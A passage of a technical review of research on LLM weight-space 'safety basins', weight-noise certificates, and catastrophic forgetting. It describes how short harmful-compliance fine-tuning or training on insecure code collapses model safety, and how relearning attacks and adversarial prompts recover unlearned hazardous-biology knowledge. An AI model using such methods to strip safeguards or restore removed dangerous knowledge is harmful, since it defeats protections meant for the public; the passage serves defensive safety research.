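These scores come from a single random direction, but other directions gave nearly identical results. Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model showed the same pattern. The safety basin was as wide as the knowledge basin in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral.

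The flat region grows with model size. In the Qwen2.5 series, the 0.5-billion-weight model has almost no flat region, and the 32-billion-weight model's is nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. For a given amount of noise per weight, the length of the noise also grows with the square root of the number of weights, so the 32-billion-weight model tolerates random changes about four times as long as the 7-billion-weight model does. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) similarly reports that wider networks become almost insensitive to a random change, but its experiments kept the total length of the change roughly constant, so each weight in a wider network received less noise.

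Under equal noise, the width of a basin also depends on how a model's weights are scaled. Peng and colleagues' layer-by-layer scaling removes much of this dependence, at least when whole layers are rescaled.

### Why second derivatives miss the collapse

Chen and colleagues' models always output the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). A small change to the weights alters the probabilities but doesn't change the answer unless a different token becomes the most probable. The score on each question is therefore constant within regions of weight space and jumps at their boundaries. The second-order approximation predicts no loss of ability at any noise level, as with a classifier's 0-1 loss.

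Fitting a curvature to the measured scores does not help either. When the noise level doubles from 0.0015 to 0.003, the drop in the coding score quadruples from 0.02 to 0.08, as a quadratic would predict. When the noise level doubles again to 0.006, the quadratic predicts a drop of 0.32, but the score drops by 0.88, to zero.

The cross-entropy depends on the probabilities themselves, and Chen and colleagues found that a likelihood-based benchmark changes smoothly with noise. They also found that the cross-entropy of a small GPT-2 model rose faster than quadratically at larger noise levels. It was 3.05 without noise, and rose by 0.02 at a noise level of 0.005 and by 0.08 at 0.01. In a quadratic approximation, both rises correspond to a Hessian trace of about 1,600. With that trace, the approximation gives a rise of 0.32 at 0.02 and 0.98 at 0.035, but the measured rises were 0.63 and 4.36.

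Chen and colleagues argue that the flat region is more than an effect of thresholds. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for help breaking into a government database and repeated the request with nine noisy copies of the model. Every copy refused, but in different words, so the noise had changed some tokens without changing the meaning. The example involves one prompt and one kind of answer, and it doesn't show whether longer chains of reasoning are equally stable.

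Peng and colleagues found no flat region for knowledge, as scores on three MMLU subjects changed gradually and unevenly. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's use of likelihoods instead of generated answers, although Peng and colleagues do not describe their scores that way.

### The steepest direction and the direction of fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the worst direction, the weight change that raises the loss most, while keeping its length equal to that of the Gaussian noise. All scores had collapsed at the first step they plotted. That step is short compared with the noise but not in absolute terms, since even a noise level of 0.0005 corresponds to a length of 44 for Qwen2.5-7B.

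Fine-tuning follows neither a random direction nor the worst one. Chen and colleagues took three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and extended the line from the original weights to each:

- Towards the developers' own long-context version, the scores behaved much as they did under random noise.
- Towards a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, the flat region was narrower.
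- Towards a version trained for ten steps to comply with harmful requests, safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities remained.

A model can also leave the safety basin without being trained on openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning models on code with hidden security flaws made them give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. When Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B along the gradient for insecure code, safety fell much sooner than along the gradient for secure code. General knowledge lasted about as long in both directions.

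### A certificate for weights

Let S(w) be the benchmark score at weights w, between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues define a σ-basin by the condition

S(w) − E[S(w + U)] ≤ τ,

where U is Gaussian noise of level σ and τ is a small tolerance. If 1 − S is the loss, this condition limits the perturbation gap to τ.

The slope argument behind the image certificate applies to any function between 0 and 1, so weights can take the place of pixels. Let p be the average score under noise, E[S(w + U)]. After any change Δ to the weights, the theorem guarantees

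E[S(w + Δ + U)] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ).

It needs no second derivatives and makes no assumption about the data or method used for fine-tuning.

Their main example is the safety of Qwen2.5-7B at σ = 0.003, where they estimate with 99% confidence that p is at least 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 when ‖Δ‖ reaches 0.0038. The noise vector has a length of about 260, which is 68,000 times the length of that Δ. As with images, only the noise along a single direction affects the guarantee, and here that is typically 0.003.

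Chen and colleagues measured the length of several real changes to this model. The last column divides each length by 0.0038.

| Change to the weights | Length | Multiple of the certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 | 65 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 820 |
| From the base model to the chat model | 26 | 6,800 |
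| From the chat model to its long-context version | 152 | 40,000 |

Even for the shortest update, the guaranteed safety score is below 10⁻¹¹⁰. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that none of these updates lies within their guaranteed region, which they say extends to a distance of 0.01. That figure is generous, because the theorem guarantees a score of only 0.02 at that distance.

More testing would not extend the certified distance to the length of the shortest update. Even if all 100,000 noisy test answers had been safe, the guarantee would fall to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.012. The paper's main text gives the noise level as 0.003, but its appendix gives 0.03 for what appears to be the same example. With a noise level of 0.03, the certified distance would be 0.038, still only about half the length of the shortest update.

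The certificate applies only when the model is used with noise in its weights. Chen and colleagues propose drawing the noise once and bound the resulting error using the steepest slope of the unsmoothed score. A score with jumps has no finite steepest slope, so the bound gives no guarantee in that case.

They expect larger models to do better because basins widen with size and very wide networks need only tiny changes to learn a new task. However, the certificate depends on the total length of the change. Their derivation bounds this length by a constant but does not show that it shrinks with size, since each weight moves less but there are more weights. The guarantee would cover larger models only if the tolerated σ grew to about the length of a whole update.

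Chen and colleagues also call the fine-tuned models safe from forgetting because their updates are shorter than the noise, whose length they put at 251. Length alone cannot establish this, because the AdvBench update is the shortest in the table but points in a direction along which safety collapses quickly.

### Pre-training with noisy weights

The theorem does not show whether a model that tolerates more noise forgets less in practice. To test this, Chen and colleagues pre-trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They trained it with weight noise at a level of 0.01, without pairing U and −U.

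After 300,000 steps, the noise-trained model had a cross-entropy of 2.97 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.94 for the ordinarily trained model. Both models then trained on Alpaca without noise. Cross-entropy on OpenWebText rose to 3.37 for the noise-trained model and 3.49 for the ordinarily trained one, so noise training reduced the increase from 0.55 to 0.40.

A second set of models was pre-trained for 40,000 steps to compare noise training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and with continuous dropout, which multiplies the network's internal activations by random factors. The table gives the cross-entropy on OpenWebText with Gaussian noise of level 0.035 added to the weights, and after fine-tuning had moved the weights by a distance of 3.9. C4 is another collection of web pages.

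| Pre-training method | No change | Noise | Fine-tuned on C4 | On mathematics | On code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| SAM, step 0.1 | 3.06 | 6.62 | 8.64 | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| SAM, step 1.0 | 3.08 | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| Dropout, noise 0.1 | 3.06 | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| Dropout, noise 0.4 | 3.23 | 3.72 | 7.60 | 7.47 | 7.87 |
| Gaussian weight noise | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

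The table leaves out the Alpaca results because the published figures for ordinary training are nearly identical to those for random noise, which suggests an error.

Gaussian weight noise gave the lowest loss in every column except the first. The other rows contradict Chen and colleagues' conclusion that resistance to noise translates directly into resistance to forgetting. The model with weak dropout tolerated noise much better than the ordinary model but forgot more on all three datasets. The model with strong dropout tolerated noise almost as well as the noise-trained model, but its loss after fine-tuning on mathematics was 7.47, compared with 4.57 for the noise-trained model.

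Noise training was also not the best method at distances up to about 1.7, where SAM with the larger step had a lower loss on all three datasets. The comparison somewhat favours SAM, because the runs used the same number of steps and SAM needs twice as much computation per step.

Chen and colleagues' measurements show that fine-tuning does more harm than random noise of equal length, although they reason that fine-tuning on suitable data should do less because it is meant to improve the model. The noise in the table has a length of 394, about 100 times the fine-tuning distance. According to the curvature estimated above, noise of length 3.9 would raise the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.0001, while fine-tuning on C4 over the same distance raised it by 5.5.

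### Comparing forgetting at equal learning

Two models whose weights have moved equally far may have learned different amounts. On Alpaca, the noise-trained and ordinary GPT-2 models learned at nearly the same rate, so greater stability did not mean slower learning there. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) and *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) address the problem more directly by comparing models that have reached the same loss on the new task. Both also test the pre-trained weights by adding Gaussian noise scaled to the size of each layer or weight matrix. The first paper uses noise of 0.9% to 2.5% of a layer's length and concludes that sharpness-aware pre-training reduces forgetting. This is consistent with the good results of the larger SAM step at short distances.

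Evolution strategies train on a noise-averaged objective, but this does not protect old abilities if the objective contains only the new task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on an arithmetic puzzle. Evolution strategies performed about as well as GRPO but moved the weights about 1,000 times as far, and the model steadily lost the one earlier skill that the study tracked.

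*TuneAhead* (2026) uses weight noise to predict how well fine-tuning will work. One of its predictors is the average rise in loss over several noise draws, measured after a short trial run. It measures this rise directly rather than estimating the Hessian trace, because such estimates are unstable and take too much computation for large language models.

### From weights to input tokens

Chen and colleagues also try to extend the certificate to changes in the prompt. A language model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which stores one vector per token. Replacing one token with another has the same effect on this step as keeping the prompt and overwriting the first token's vector with the second's. If k tokens change and the distances between the old and new vectors are r₁, …, r_k, the equivalent change to the weights has length √(r₁² + … + r_k²). The theorem can then use this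 length as ‖Δ‖.

For σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the combined distance would have to stay below 0.0038 to guarantee a score above 0.5. Chen and colleagues find that some pairs of tokens, such as the same word with and without a leading space, have very similar vectors, but only a small fraction of substitutions are close enough to be harmless.

The argument is presented as heuristic. Overwriting a token's vector changes every occurrence of that token, whereas an attacker can replace just one occurrence. The argument also doesn't cover attacks that add tokens or that use unusual capitalisation to change how the text is split into tokens. Many attacks on chat models add a long string to the prompt, so the result has little bearing on them.

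### Making unlearned knowledge harder to recover

Weight noise can also make unlearning harder to reverse. Unlearning methods train a model to lose specific knowledge, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons, but a relearning attack can often restore it by fine-tuning on a few of the removed texts. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia et al., 2025) compares several ways of making the unlearned state more stable. One method replaces the unlearning loss with its average under Gaussian noise added to the weights, estimated from three noise draws. Training then favours weights that can be changed slightly without restoring the knowledge.

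The test used Zephyr-7B and multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The table gives the share of wrong answers, so higher values mean more successful unlearning, and random guessing among four answers would give 0.75. The attacks trained on 20 or 60 texts for one round, or on 20 texts for three rounds.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | 20 texts | 60 texts | 20 texts, three rounds |
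|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| With Gaussian averaging | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| With SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Gaussian averaging helped against every attack, but SAM helped more in all three cases shown. This is plausible because the attacker chooses the direction of the update, and SAM trains against an unfavourable direction. Both methods slightly lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 0.44 to 0.41 with Gaussian averaging and 0.42 with SAM. Adversarial prompts, which do not change the weights, undid none of the unlearning in either model but much of it in the standard model.
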